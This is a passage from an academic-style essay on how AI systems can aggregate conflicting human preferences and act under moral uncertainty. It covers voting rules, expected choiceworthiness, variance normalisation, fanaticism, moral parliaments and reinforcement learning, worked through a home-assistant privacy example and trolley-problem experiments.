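Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory, the study of voting rules and other ways of making group decisions, should guide how developers use conflicting human feedback. The hidden Borda count supports their view because developers are already combining people's preferences and should know which rule they are using and what its faults are. The theory also provides properties to check for. Conitzer and colleagues emphasise that adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't change the result and that voters shouldn't gain by lying. The Borda count fails on both. An earlier paper by Conitzer and others, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote, suggests that a group's combined view may also be morally better than any one person's because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

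Baum and Slavkovik reply that voting can't replace moral reasoning, because it only moves the moral questions into the design of the vote.

In the messages item, none of the five annotators is the partner whose messages might be read, and that person arguably has more right to a say than any of them. Whether "read" ranks above "ask" depends on whether "do nothing" is also an option. With all three options available, plurality picks "read" and the Borda count picks "ask". The choice of annotators, options and voting rule is not purely technical, since each affects whether the system violates somebody's privacy.

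Even the principle that a voting rule should ignore who cast each vote is open to question. Baum and Slavkovik point out that a person's cultural background and experience may be morally relevant. Some decisions may not belong to the group either. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who believes that nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block nude images. Letting all users vote on what the phone shows would override that person's authority over it. But a developer can't just add a rule that protects personal decisions, because Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no voting rule can always give at least two people the final say over one personal choice each and also respect every unanimous preference.

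Baum and Slavkovik also separate *social aggregation*, which combines different people's views, from *moral aggregation*, which combines the moral considerations that bear on one decision. They illustrate moral aggregation with a content moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up exposes the child but preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. The system needs a rule for weighing these considerations even if nobody disagrees about what they are.

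Baum and Slavkovik are right that voting doesn't make a system morally neutral, because it moves the moral question to the choice of voting procedure. That can still be progress, since people who will never agree about snooping may agree on a fair way to decide what a shared device should do. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want developers to state the moral assumptions behind a voting procedure and leave them open to challenge and revision.

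A developer can begin by running the same predicted votes through several reasonable rules, with different juries and different sets of options. If the same option wins every time, the disputed choices about procedure did not affect that decision. If the winner changes, as it does on the messages item, she has to defend the rule as well as point to the votes.

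## Choosing between options when moral theories conflict

A voting rule deals with disagreement between people, but a developer deciding alone may still not know which moral theory is right. She could then be unsure what her home assistant should do for a user who suspects an affair.

Suppose she takes two theories seriously. She has a credence of 0.7 in an outcome-based theory, on which reading the partner's messages is best because it settles the matter fastest. Asking the partner is nearly as good, and doing nothing lets the suspicion grow. She has a credence of 0.3 in a rights-based theory, on which reading the messages is wrong and asking is slightly worse than doing nothing because a question puts the partner under some pressure. The numbers in the table are choiceworthiness scores. For now, we assume that a point on one theory matters as much as a point on the other.

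| Option | Outcome-based theory (0.7) | Rights-based theory (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the messages | 10 | 0 |
| Ask the partner | 8 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

In their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask which option is *appropriate*, meaning the one that a rational and morally conscientious person with the decision-maker's credences in moral theories would prefer. An appropriate option may still turn out to be wrong, just as a sensible bet may lose. The three also think most people should be less sure of their moral views than they are. In psychological studies, people who claim to be 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and ethics is unlikely to be an exception.

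### Following the theory you believe most

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Here that means choosing "read". The rule does not require comparing one theory's scores with another's.

The rule's answers depend on how the developer counts theories. Suppose she realises that the outcome-based theory comes in three slightly different versions, and she divides her credence between them as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. All three favour reading the messages. But the rights-based theory, still at 0.3, is now her favourite, so the rule switches to "do nothing" even though she has learned nothing new about privacy or affairs.

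Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as versions of the same one if the person choosing is certain she will never face a situation where they prescribe different actions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this splits theories much too finely. They imagine someone with a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The versions differ only in rare cases. Even when all 98 oppose what utilitarianism recommends, she would have to follow utilitarianism because it is the single theory in which she has the most credence.

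A related rule, My Favourite Option, adds up the credence behind each option and picks the one most likely to be best. "Read" gets 0.7, "do nothing" gets 0.3 and "ask" gets 0. These totals stay the same however finely the developer divides the theories, which solves the counting problem. But neither rule can choose "ask", because it comes second on both theories, even though asking never loses more than two points and reading the messages loses ten if the rights-based theory is true.

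A medical example from the book has the same structure. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If she gives the human the whole vial, the human has a welfare of 50 and the chimpanzee dies. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee has a welfare of 100 and the human dies. If she splits the drug, each has a welfare of 49. Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, but giving either patient the whole vial risks a grave wrong. Anyone who thinks Susan should split the drug has to reject every rule that chooses only options that some theory ranks first.

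### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The main rival rule multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, then adds up the results:

EC(a) = Σ C(T_i) × CW_i(a)

C(T_i) is the credence in theory i, and CW_i(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a under that theory. "Read" scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, "ask" scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3, and "do nothing" scores 3.0, so the rule picks "ask". In Susan's case, splitting the drug scores 73.5 and each alternative scores 50.

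The developer doesn't need precise credences to use this rule. With these scores, "ask" ranks first whenever her credence in the outcome-based theory is between about 0.11 and 0.82.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts, for which the standard approach is to maximise expected utility. People can bet sensibly even on mathematical truths, which could not have been false. Someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth decimal digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if that digit is 7. The analogy therefore doesn't fail just because moral truths aren't matters of chance and a true moral theory presumably could not have been false.

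Factual and moral uncertainty can be hard to separate. In one example, Sophie is sure that eating a person would be wrong, but unsure whether a chicken counts as a person. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort classifying her doubt before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

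This is a good argument against ignoring moral uncertainty, but it supports averaging only if the theories' scores are on a common scale. Sepielli (2018) uses the name "moral uncertaintism" for the view that we should treat the two kinds of uncertainty more or less alike. Sepielli lists the view's three most serious problems as how to compare theories, how to give moral claims intermediate probabilities (which the π example addresses), and what to do when we are uncertain about the decision rule itself.

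### Comparing one theory's scores with another's

The scores in the table run from 0 to 10 only because the developer chose those numbers. For many theories, the scores show only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Such a theory has an *interval scale*, like a temperature scale, and the developer can multiply all its scores by a positive number without changing the theory. Scores of 0, 900 and 1,000 therefore represent the rights-based theory as well as 0, 9 and 10 do.

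With the larger scores, the expected choiceworthiness of "read" is still 7.0, but "ask" gets 275.6 and "do nothing" gets 300, so "do nothing" wins. "Ask" wins if the multiplier is between about 0.52 and 18.7, "read" wins below that range, and "do nothing" wins above it. If neither theory determines the multiplier, the developer has chosen the assistant's behaviour by choosing units. This difficulty is called the *problem of intertheoretic comparisons*.

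Sometimes theories share a unit. Susan's two views agree about the value of human welfare and differ only over chimpanzees, so she can use human welfare as a common measure. But agreement on some cases doesn't guarantee a stable common measure. Utilitarians and prioritarians both think that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but the ratio between their scales can depend on which people are saved. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a version of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length in years. For people aged 16 who would gain nine more years, saving a second person adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian one. For people aged 64 who would gain the same nine years, it adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale and still 9 on the utilitarian one. One prioritarian unit is worth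 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

When theories share no common unit, a developer can try to give each one equal influence before weighting by credence. Ted Lockhart suggested rescaling the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. In the example, both theories already have a gap of ten points, so "ask" wins. However, theories with equal gaps can still have unequal influence, because a theory that puts half the options at the top and half at the bottom will affect more choices than one that puts nearly all of them in the middle.

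MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to give every theory's scores the same *variance*, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. They call this method variance voting. It has four steps.

1. Find each theory's mean score. The outcome-based theory's is 6 and the rights-based theory's is 6.33.
2. Find the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The results are 4.32 and 4.50.
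3. Subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply by the credences and add.

| Option | Outcome-based, normalised | Rights-based, normalised | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the messages | 0.93 | −1.41 | 0.23 |
| Ask the partner | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Do nothing | −1.39 | 0.82 | −0.73 |

"Ask" wins. It still wins if the developer multiplies the rights-based scores by 100, because their standard deviation also rises a hundredfold and the normalised scores stay the same.

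The result can still depend on which options are available. Suppose the assistant has to act, so the developer removes "do nothing". With two options, every theory that ranks one above the other gives them normalised scores of 1 and −1. "Read" then gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and "ask" gets −0.4, so the assistant reads the messages. Without normalisation, "ask" would win 8.3 to 7.0. In any choice between two options, normalising within the choice gives the same answer as My Favourite Option and ignores how much better one option is than the other under each theory.

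A developer can avoid this by calculating the standard deviations over a large reference set of decisions. A theory on which the current case is unusually important then keeps its extra weight. But the result can depend on which set she chooses. If the outcome-based scores vary 25 times as much as the rights-based scores across her set, "do nothing" beats "ask" even with the original numbers. The scores might well vary this way in a set full of medical emergencies, because few of them raise questions about privacy.

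Another way to equalise theories is to give each one the same total amount of choiceworthiness to distribute, as *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) proposes. Dividing each theory's scores by their sum also favours "ask" here. But that calculation needs a meaningful zero point, because adding 1,000 to every outcome-based score would make "do nothing" win, even though the gaps between options stay the same.

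### Fanaticism

The factor of 100 has so far been an arbitrary choice of units, but it could also be a real moral claim. The rights-based theory may imply that invading someone's privacy is far graver than anything at stake in the case under the outcome-based theory. Expected choiceworthiness then correctly reflects the theories when it favors "do nothing", and a theory with a credence of 0.3 determines the choice alone. Even a credence of 0.001 is enough if the multiplier exceeds about 8,000. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for this problem, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the decision because so much would be at stake if it were true.

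*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. A collapsed person lies in the right room. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right −2. Under a duty-based theory, which has a credence of 0.01, rescuing a person in plain danger is an almost absolute obligation, so the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right.

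They also prove that this can always happen under expected choiceworthiness. Whatever theories and options a system starts with, and however small a credence one picks, someone could add theories that have no more than that credence but still determine how the options are ranked. The proof relies on the new theories having scores far enough apart.

Two proposed rules adapt statistical methods for handling outliers to keep theories with extreme scores from dominating the choice. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest scores for each option before averaging, up to a set share of credence at each end. The *highest median* rule ranks options by their median score, with theories weighted by credence. Trimming prevents domination by theories whose combined credence is no larger than the share trimmed at each end, and the median rule prevents it when their combined credence is below one half.

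Neither remedy does well on the messages example with the rights-based scores multiplied by 100. If the developer trims less than 0.3, the whole rights-based theory stays in and "do nothing" wins. If she trims 0.3 or more, the theory is removed and "read" wins, so no amount of trimming leads to "ask". The median rule picks "read" on either scale, because a theory with more than half the credence always supplies the middle score. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring every other theory in this way may be a serious drawback, and they suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

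Variance normalisation would send the robot to the left room, since there are only two options and utilitarianism has nearly all the credence. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, and they argue that developers can't simply normalise away differences in the size of the theories' scores. Their argument is reasonable if the duty-based theory really implies a score of −10,000. But they describe its scores as numbers standing in for the force of an obligation, and the averaging rule would have sent the robot left if they had used −10 instead. Before replacing that rule, a developer should check whether there is a reason to use such a large number.

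High stakes don't always make a conclusion fanatical, either. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Someone who doubts this might still reason that they should give, because giving is certainly permissible and keeping the money might be gravely wrong. Brian Weatherson distrusts such arguments because, like Pascal's wager, they derive a requirement from a small chance that a view is right. MacAskill and colleagues share some of his suspicion and reply that the argument ignores what is lost by giving if Singer is wrong. Assuming it costs about $3,200 to save a child's life, they roughly estimate that failing to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving needlessly if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as bad. A credence of 0.1 in Singer's view would then require giving, but a credence below 0.01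 would not. Credences matter here only because the estimate has an upper limit, which comes from intuitions about how much a person should sacrifice to improve a drowning child's chances.

### Theories that only rank options, or forbid them

Some theories provide no scores to average. In Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. MacAskill and colleagues don't think it makes sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. For such theories, they recommend the Borda count, with each theory's points weighted by the credence in that theory.

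In one example, a judge is almost certain that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. She divides her credence among three moral theories.

| Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

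My Favourite Theory would have the judge convict an innocent man. The Borda rule gives an option two points for each theory that ranks it first and one for each that ranks it second, weighted by her confidence in the theory. The retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. The retrial also beats each alternative head-to-head, but Borda avoids a flaw in rules based on such comparisons, under which becoming more confident in a theory can change the decision to an option that the theory ranks lower.

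However, rankings leave out a lot of information. If both theories in the messages example only ranked the options, "read" would get 1.4 points, "ask" 1.0 and "do nothing" 0.6. "Ask" loses because the ranks don't show how close it comes to the top under each theory. If the credences were equal, all three options would tie, although many people would still prefer the compromise, "ask". MacAskill and colleagues accept the tie because they assume no special aversion to risk.

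Absolute prohibitions are even harder to handle. Suppose the rights-based theory permits asking or doing nothing but forbids reading the messages, whatever the benefit. A developer could score "read" at minus infinity, but then any credence in the theory above zero would rule out reading. If a second theory absolutely forbade asking and a third absolutely forbade doing nothing, every option would score minus infinity and the rule would give no guidance.

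Alternatively, the developer can treat the prohibition as a two-level ranking, with "ask" and "do nothing" tied above "read". If she converts this ranking to Borda points, normalises their variance and combines them with the outcome-based scores, "ask" wins. But "read" would win if her credence in the rights-based theory fell below about 0.18. People who believe in the prohibition will object that a ranking misrepresents it, since they think no benefit could justify breaking it. To satisfy them, the developer would have to rule out any option forbidden by an absolute theory to which she gives even slight credence.

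### A parliament of theories

Another approach is to imagine delegates of different moral theories bargaining over the choice. Nick Bostrom outlined this idea, called the *moral parliament*, in 2009, and Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in detail. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence in it, and the appropriate choice is the one the parliament would reach.

In a parliament of 100, the outcome-based theory has 70 delegates and the rights-based theory has 30. Under simple majority rule, the 70 would vote for "read" and have no reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If everyone votes for their first choice, "read" has a 70 per cent chance of winning and "do nothing" has a 30 per cent chance. This lottery is worth 7 points to the outcome-based delegates and 3 to the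 rights-based ones. "Ask" is worth 8 points to the outcome-based delegates and 9 to the rights-based ones, so both groups do better by agreeing to vote for it.

This bargain doesn't require comparing the two scales. If the rights-based scores were a hundred times as large, those delegates would compare 900 with 300 and still prefer "ask". They also wouldn't gain any seats, so a theory can't take over the parliament by having extremely large scores.

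The delegates could also settle on other bargains. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of "ask" and a 40 per cent chance of "read" is worth 8.8 to the outcome-based delegates and 5.4 to the others, so both groups would prefer it to no agreement. A designer therefore needs a theory of bargaining to predict the result. If the outcome-based theory had more than 80 per cent of the seats, its delegates would do better by rejecting a deal that guaranteed "ask".

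When delegates in a moral parliament fail to reach a bargain, the machine picks an option at random, giving each option a chance equal to its share of the delegates' votes. If one delegate in a hundred insists on something appalling, a machine that faced the same choice a million times would choose that option about ten thousand times. A designer could ban the worst options in advance, but she would then be relying on moral judgements that the delegates never debated.

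Newberry and Ord also use the parliament as a general framework, in which other rules for moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different procedures. The *Moral Uncertainty* page of an online AI safety textbook recommends simulated parliaments for AI systems because they could adapt as values change, favour compromise over fanatical options and make a system's reasoning easier to inspect. The example supports the claim about compromise, provided the voting rule gives the larger party a reason to bargain. A simulation will make the reasoning easier to inspect only if its delegates represent their theories accurately.

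### Does moral uncertainty affect what anyone ought to do?

Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the project behind all these rules. They hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, and that credence in a false theory makes no difference. If the rights-based theory is true, the assistant ought to do nothing, and the developer's confidence in the other theory is a mistake.

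MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value but isn't sure. Choosing the foie gras risks doing wrong for no gain, which seems a poor choice even if animal welfare turns out not to matter. They conclude that "ought" can refer either to what the true moral theory requires or to what is sensible given a person's beliefs. Susan needs both senses to describe her decision, because she is certain that splitting the drug isn't the best option but still has good reason to split it.

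Weatherson also argues that a good person cares about friends, promises and suffering, and that caring about rightness itself is a kind of fetish. But people can care about both. He accepts that someone might reasonably avoid an act because it could be cowardly. A person who cares about kindness and honesty can likewise be unsure which matters more, and needs some way to decide what to do despite that doubt.

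Harman objects that if acting sensibly on one's moral beliefs were always enough to avoid blame, a fanatic who felt certain that an atrocity was right would be blameless for committing it. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty is no excuse, and defend only people like Susan who have done their best with the evidence and arguments available.

Choosing between these rules may also lead to a regress. Suppose the developer is unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which favours "ask", or to follow her favourite theory, which favours "read". She seems to need a further rule for choosing between them, and may be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody can hold infinitely many doubts at once, so each person can act on the lowest-level rule she isn't uncertain about. But they concede that every approach has to impose some rule even on people who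 reject it.

The regress is less of a problem for software, because a developer has to settle on some procedure. She can't program an assistant to follow the true theory if she doesn't know which one it is. Weatherson and Harman could still object that a reasonable procedure doesn't make the result right, and the developer should accept this. If the assistant shows someone a partner's private messages and the rights-based theory is true, it has wronged the partner, however carefully the developer chose the credences.

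### Bogosian's case for uncertain machines

In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) summarise his two main reasons in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and can turn a design decision into an ideological fight. The second is that when experts are spread over many theories, any single theory a designer picks is unlikely to be the right one.

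His procedure combines several of the methods above.

1. Merge the theories whose scores are comparable into one, by taking their credence-weighted average.
2. Give Borda scores to the options under each theory that only ranks them.
3. Divide every set of scores by its standard deviation over a representative set of actions.
4. Multiply by the credences, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

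If the outcome-based theory scores the options and the rights-based theory only ranks them, "ask" beats "read" by 0.32 to 0.28 (with each theory's scores centred on their mean). The margin is larger when both theories provide scores, because the rights-based theory's ranking doesn't show that asking is almost as good as doing nothing.

Takeshita and colleagues built a trial version by training three language models on the parts of the ETHICS dataset that deal with utilitarianism, duties and virtues, then combining the models' outputs with equal credences. They report that the results correlated to some extent with commonsense morality. They found it hard to choose representative actions, so they calculated standard deviations from the options in each decision. This is the version that makes the assistant read the messages when "do nothing" isn't available.

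The training data is a more basic limitation, as the researchers acknowledge. Non-specialist crowdworkers wrote it, and the utilitarian part contains ratings of how pleasant a situation is for the person described, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected. If someone reads their partner's messages out of suspicion, a model trained on those ratings might score the act by how the suspicious partner feels afterwards and leave out the partner whose privacy is at stake.

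Bogosian's statistical argument is also weaker than it seems. A single theory may well be false, but combining theories doesn't make the machine more likely to choose the best option. "Ask" isn't the best option under either theory, so it can't be best if one of them is true. The argument for choosing "Ask" is that it avoids large losses, but that depends on a disputable method of comparing the theories or giving them equal influence.

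His hope for cooperation faces a similar difficulty. The rules in this section disagree even when everyone accepts the same theories and credences.

| Rule | Original scores | Rights-based scores × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Read | Read |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Ask | Do nothing |
| Variance normalisation | Ask | Ask |
| Borda count | Read | Read |
| Highest median | Read | Read |
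| Proportional chances, if the delegates agree on "ask" | Ask | Ask |

Engineers who disagree about privacy will probably disagree about which row and column to use, which is the same problem Baum and Slavkovik found with voting. A shared rule can still help some engineers agree. One engineer with a credence of 0.3 in the outcome-based theory and another with 0.8 could both accept "ask" under expected choiceworthiness with the original scores, but they would choose different options under My Favourite Theory. An engineer who is certain of either theory has no such reason to compromise.

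The meaning of a machine's credences also matters. Szabo and colleagues treat a credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism because nearly all its stakeholders are utilitarians. Setting credences this way amounts to voting on theories instead of actions, which makes sense if the aim is a decision that people will accept. But in the argument from factual uncertainty, a credence is a degree of belief that a theory is true, and popularity is weak evidence of that.

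## Machines that act on moral uncertainty or refer the decision to a person

A machine that weighs moral theories needs a credence for each one. The home assistant's credences of 0.7 and 0.3 were assumptions. In a working system, the credences could come from the designer's judgement, from philosophers, or from data on how people choose.

### Where credences come from

The simplest way to set a machine's credences in different moral theories is to have the designer set them. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained software agents to act on several moral theories at once. They assume that the designer fixes the credences in advance, either from her own beliefs or by surveying stakeholders. Because the agents train under many different credences, she can change the credences later without retraining the agents. She can then easily check how much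 a decision depends on the credences, but this gives her no reason to prefer one set to another.

A developer could base her credences in moral theories on the views of philosophers, who have at least studied the theories. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, about 32 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31 per cent consequentialism and 37 per cent virtue ethics. (Respondents could choose more than one.) She would still have to decide what each theory implies about a particular case, such as whether someone may read a partner's messages. Some deontologists would let a suspicious spouse read them and others wouldn't, so a credence of 0.32 in deontology doesn't determine how much weight privacy should get.

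In an article in *Minds and Machines*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus derive credences from people's choices instead. They use a *latent class choice model*, which sorts people by how they choose into a few groups that are not known in advance.

1. Each respondent makes a series of choices between options described by their features, such as how many lives a policy saves and how much it costs.
2. Each class c has its own list of weights β_c, with one weight per feature. An option's score V is the weighted sum of its features, and a softmax converts the scores into the probabilities that a member of the class will choose each option.
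3. The model estimates the weights and the class shares π_c together, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of one respondent's choices is Σ_c π_c × ∏_s P(choice s | β_c).
4. The designer treats each class as a moral theory, with π_c as the credence in it and V as the choiceworthiness of an option.

The designer also has to decide how many classes there are. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which sorted survey respondents by the ethical principles they want AI systems to follow, used the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The score was 12,147.85 with four classes and higher with three or five, so the researchers chose four. A designer who follows this procedure uses a statistical measure to decide how many moral views her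 machine recognises, and a view with few supporters may not get its own class.

Martinho and colleagues imagine a society where AI systems choose public policies. One system uses a single, morally certain model and the other uses the latent classes. The researchers highlight cases where the two choose different policies, and conclude that AI systems need to capture moral uncertainty. These cases show that the model can change which policy is chosen, but they don't show which system chose better.

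### A latent class model of the messages item

Suppose a survey rates each of the suspicious partner's options from 0 to 3 on how much certainty it provides and how far it intrudes on privacy. Reading the messages scores 3 on both, asking scores 2 for certainty and 1 for intrusion, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. The model finds two classes. The larger gives certainty a weight of 1 and intrusion a weight of −0.2, while the smaller gives them weights of 0.2 and −1.

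| Option | Larger class (0.7) | Smaller class (0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the messages | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0.96 |
| Ask the partner | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.08 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that followed only the larger class would read the messages, while one that weighed both classes would ask. But a morally certain system could reach the same totals. If its designer gave it the average of the two classes' weights, 0.76 for certainty and −0.44 for intrusion, it would score "read" at 0.96 and "ask" at 1.08. When scores are weighted sums, maximising expected choiceworthiness over classes is equivalent to using one set of averaged weights, like the list that Noothigattu and colleagues gave their self-driving car.

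The totals also depend on how consistently people answer. A choice model measures weights relative to the randomness in people's choices, so a class whose members choose more consistently gets larger weights. If the larger class cared about certainty and privacy in the same ratio but answered twice as consistently, its scores would double. "Read" would then beat "ask" by 2.64 to 2.34. This is a new form of the problem of comparing theories, and consistent answering is a strange reason to give a moral view more influence.

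A weighted sum may also misrepresent people's values. In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) give the example of a government that would pay two million euros to save a life and would torture a suspected terrorist to save one. It doesn't follow that the government should torture someone to prevent two million euros of property damage. They therefore add a penalty to the score of any option that sacrifices something people hold sacred, such as human life, for an ordinary benefit such as money.

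A designer who leaves penalties for taboo trade-offs out of a choice model can give a machine very different moral weights from the same choices. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) tested such penalties on Dutch choices about health policy. In one of its two experiments, the estimated amount people would pay to save one more patient was about 3.5 times as high in the conventional model as in the model with penalties. The penalties also varied between latent classes, and some groups of respondents showed no significant aversion to these trade-offs.

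### From 30 per cent of people to a credence of 0.3

Even if the classes describe people's views accurately, the designer needs a reason to treat a view's popularity as the probability that it is right. The best argument is that she has no grounds for trusting one respondent more than another. If she gives everyone's opinion equal weight, her credence in a view should be the average of their credences in it. If 30 per cent of people are certain of the view and the rest are certain it is false, the average is 0.3. Averaging also reduces the influence of the designer's own opinions.

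But most people aren't certain, and their choices don't show how confident they are. Suppose the 30 per cent have a credence of 0.95 in their view, while the other 70 per cent have a credence of 0.45 in that same view. The average credence is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.60, so the minority view comes out as more likely than not.

Treating people as witnesses to which view is right gives another answer. Suppose exactly one of two views is right, both were equally likely beforehand, and each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one. If three people out of ten hold a view, its probability is (0.4/0.6)⁴ / (1 + (0.4/0.6)⁴), or about 0.16. If 30 out of 100 hold it, its probability is about one in eleven million. Real people share influences, so nobody should be that confident. Still, although the share is 30 per cent in both cases, a credence based on evidence should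 depend on how many witnesses there are and how independent they are.

The share itself can change with how the choice is presented. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) sorted participants in an economic experiment into two types, one with a higher estimated degree of morality. That type made up 45 per cent of 108 participants when the experiment had neutral wording, and 64 per cent of 112 others when it was presented as a market. The first share has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Chorus and colleagues describe a clearer case, a survey in which Philip Tetlock asked people about a government that reduces taxes and the deficit by spending less on cleaning up hazardous waste, and so saves 200 lives instead of 400. Support ranged from 35 to 72 per cent depending on the framing.

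People's choices don't always express their moral beliefs. For example, someone may choose a policy because it lowers their own taxes. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that a person's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect their eventual preferences. Chorus and colleagues present their models as descriptions of how people decide, not how an ideal moral agent would.

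The share of people in a class is easier to defend as a measure of how much influence that group should have than as a degree of belief. Szabo and colleagues used credences as measures of influence for their firefighting robot. A designer who wants to treat a share of 0.3 as a degree of belief has to say how reliable she thinks the people in that class are.

### Reinforcement learning with several theories

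Philosophers usually apply the rules for moral uncertainty to a single choice, but a robot acts in many small steps, and an early step can limit what it can do later. Ecoffet and Lehman extend the rules to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time.

They replace the single reward with one choiceworthiness function per theory. W_i(s, a, s′) is how strongly theory i favours taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The long-run value of an action under theory i is

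Q_i(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t W_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

The sum starts with action a in situation s. E is the expected value, and γ is the discount for later steps, set here to 1, which means no discount. The calculation assumes that all later actions follow the compromise between the theories, because no single theory will control them.

If the theories share a scale, the agent can maximise the sum of their rewards, weighted by its credence in each theory. If they don't, Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its rewards. They test two methods.

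In *Nash voting*, a sub-agent represents each theory, and all the sub-agents have the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At each step, they cast votes for or against the available actions. The system multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no sub-agent could do better by changing only its own votes.

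The credences scale the votes rather than the budgets, because scaling the budgets can bring back the problem of counting theories. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget. A theory with a budget of 0.6 can then cast a vote of 0.77, which beats the 0.63 of a rival with a budget of 0.4. But if the designer splits the rival into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, their combined vote is 0.89 and the rival wins.

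*Variance voting* uses the normalisation described earlier, with the situations that the agent meets as the reference set:

π(s) = argmax_a Σ_i C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

Here π(s) is the chosen action, C_i is the credence in theory i, μ_i(s) is that theory's mean score in the current situation, and σ_i is the square root of its average variance across situations.

### What the trolley experiments found

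Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for between 1 and 10 people, and the agent can stand on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

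With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. Each sub-agent faces only one decision that matters, so it puts its whole voting budget on the action it ranks highest, whether the stakes are high or low. With variance voting, the result depended on the stakes. The table gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches. These thresholds were calculated for a simplified version with a single choice, where every value of X from 1 to 10 is equally likely.

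| People on the track | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Nash voting did better when each episode contained two trolley problems and the sub-agents didn't know how many people the second would involve. In these episodes, the sub-agents saved some of their budget when the first problem had low stakes.

In a second experiment, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people as a compromise, or do nothing.

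| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
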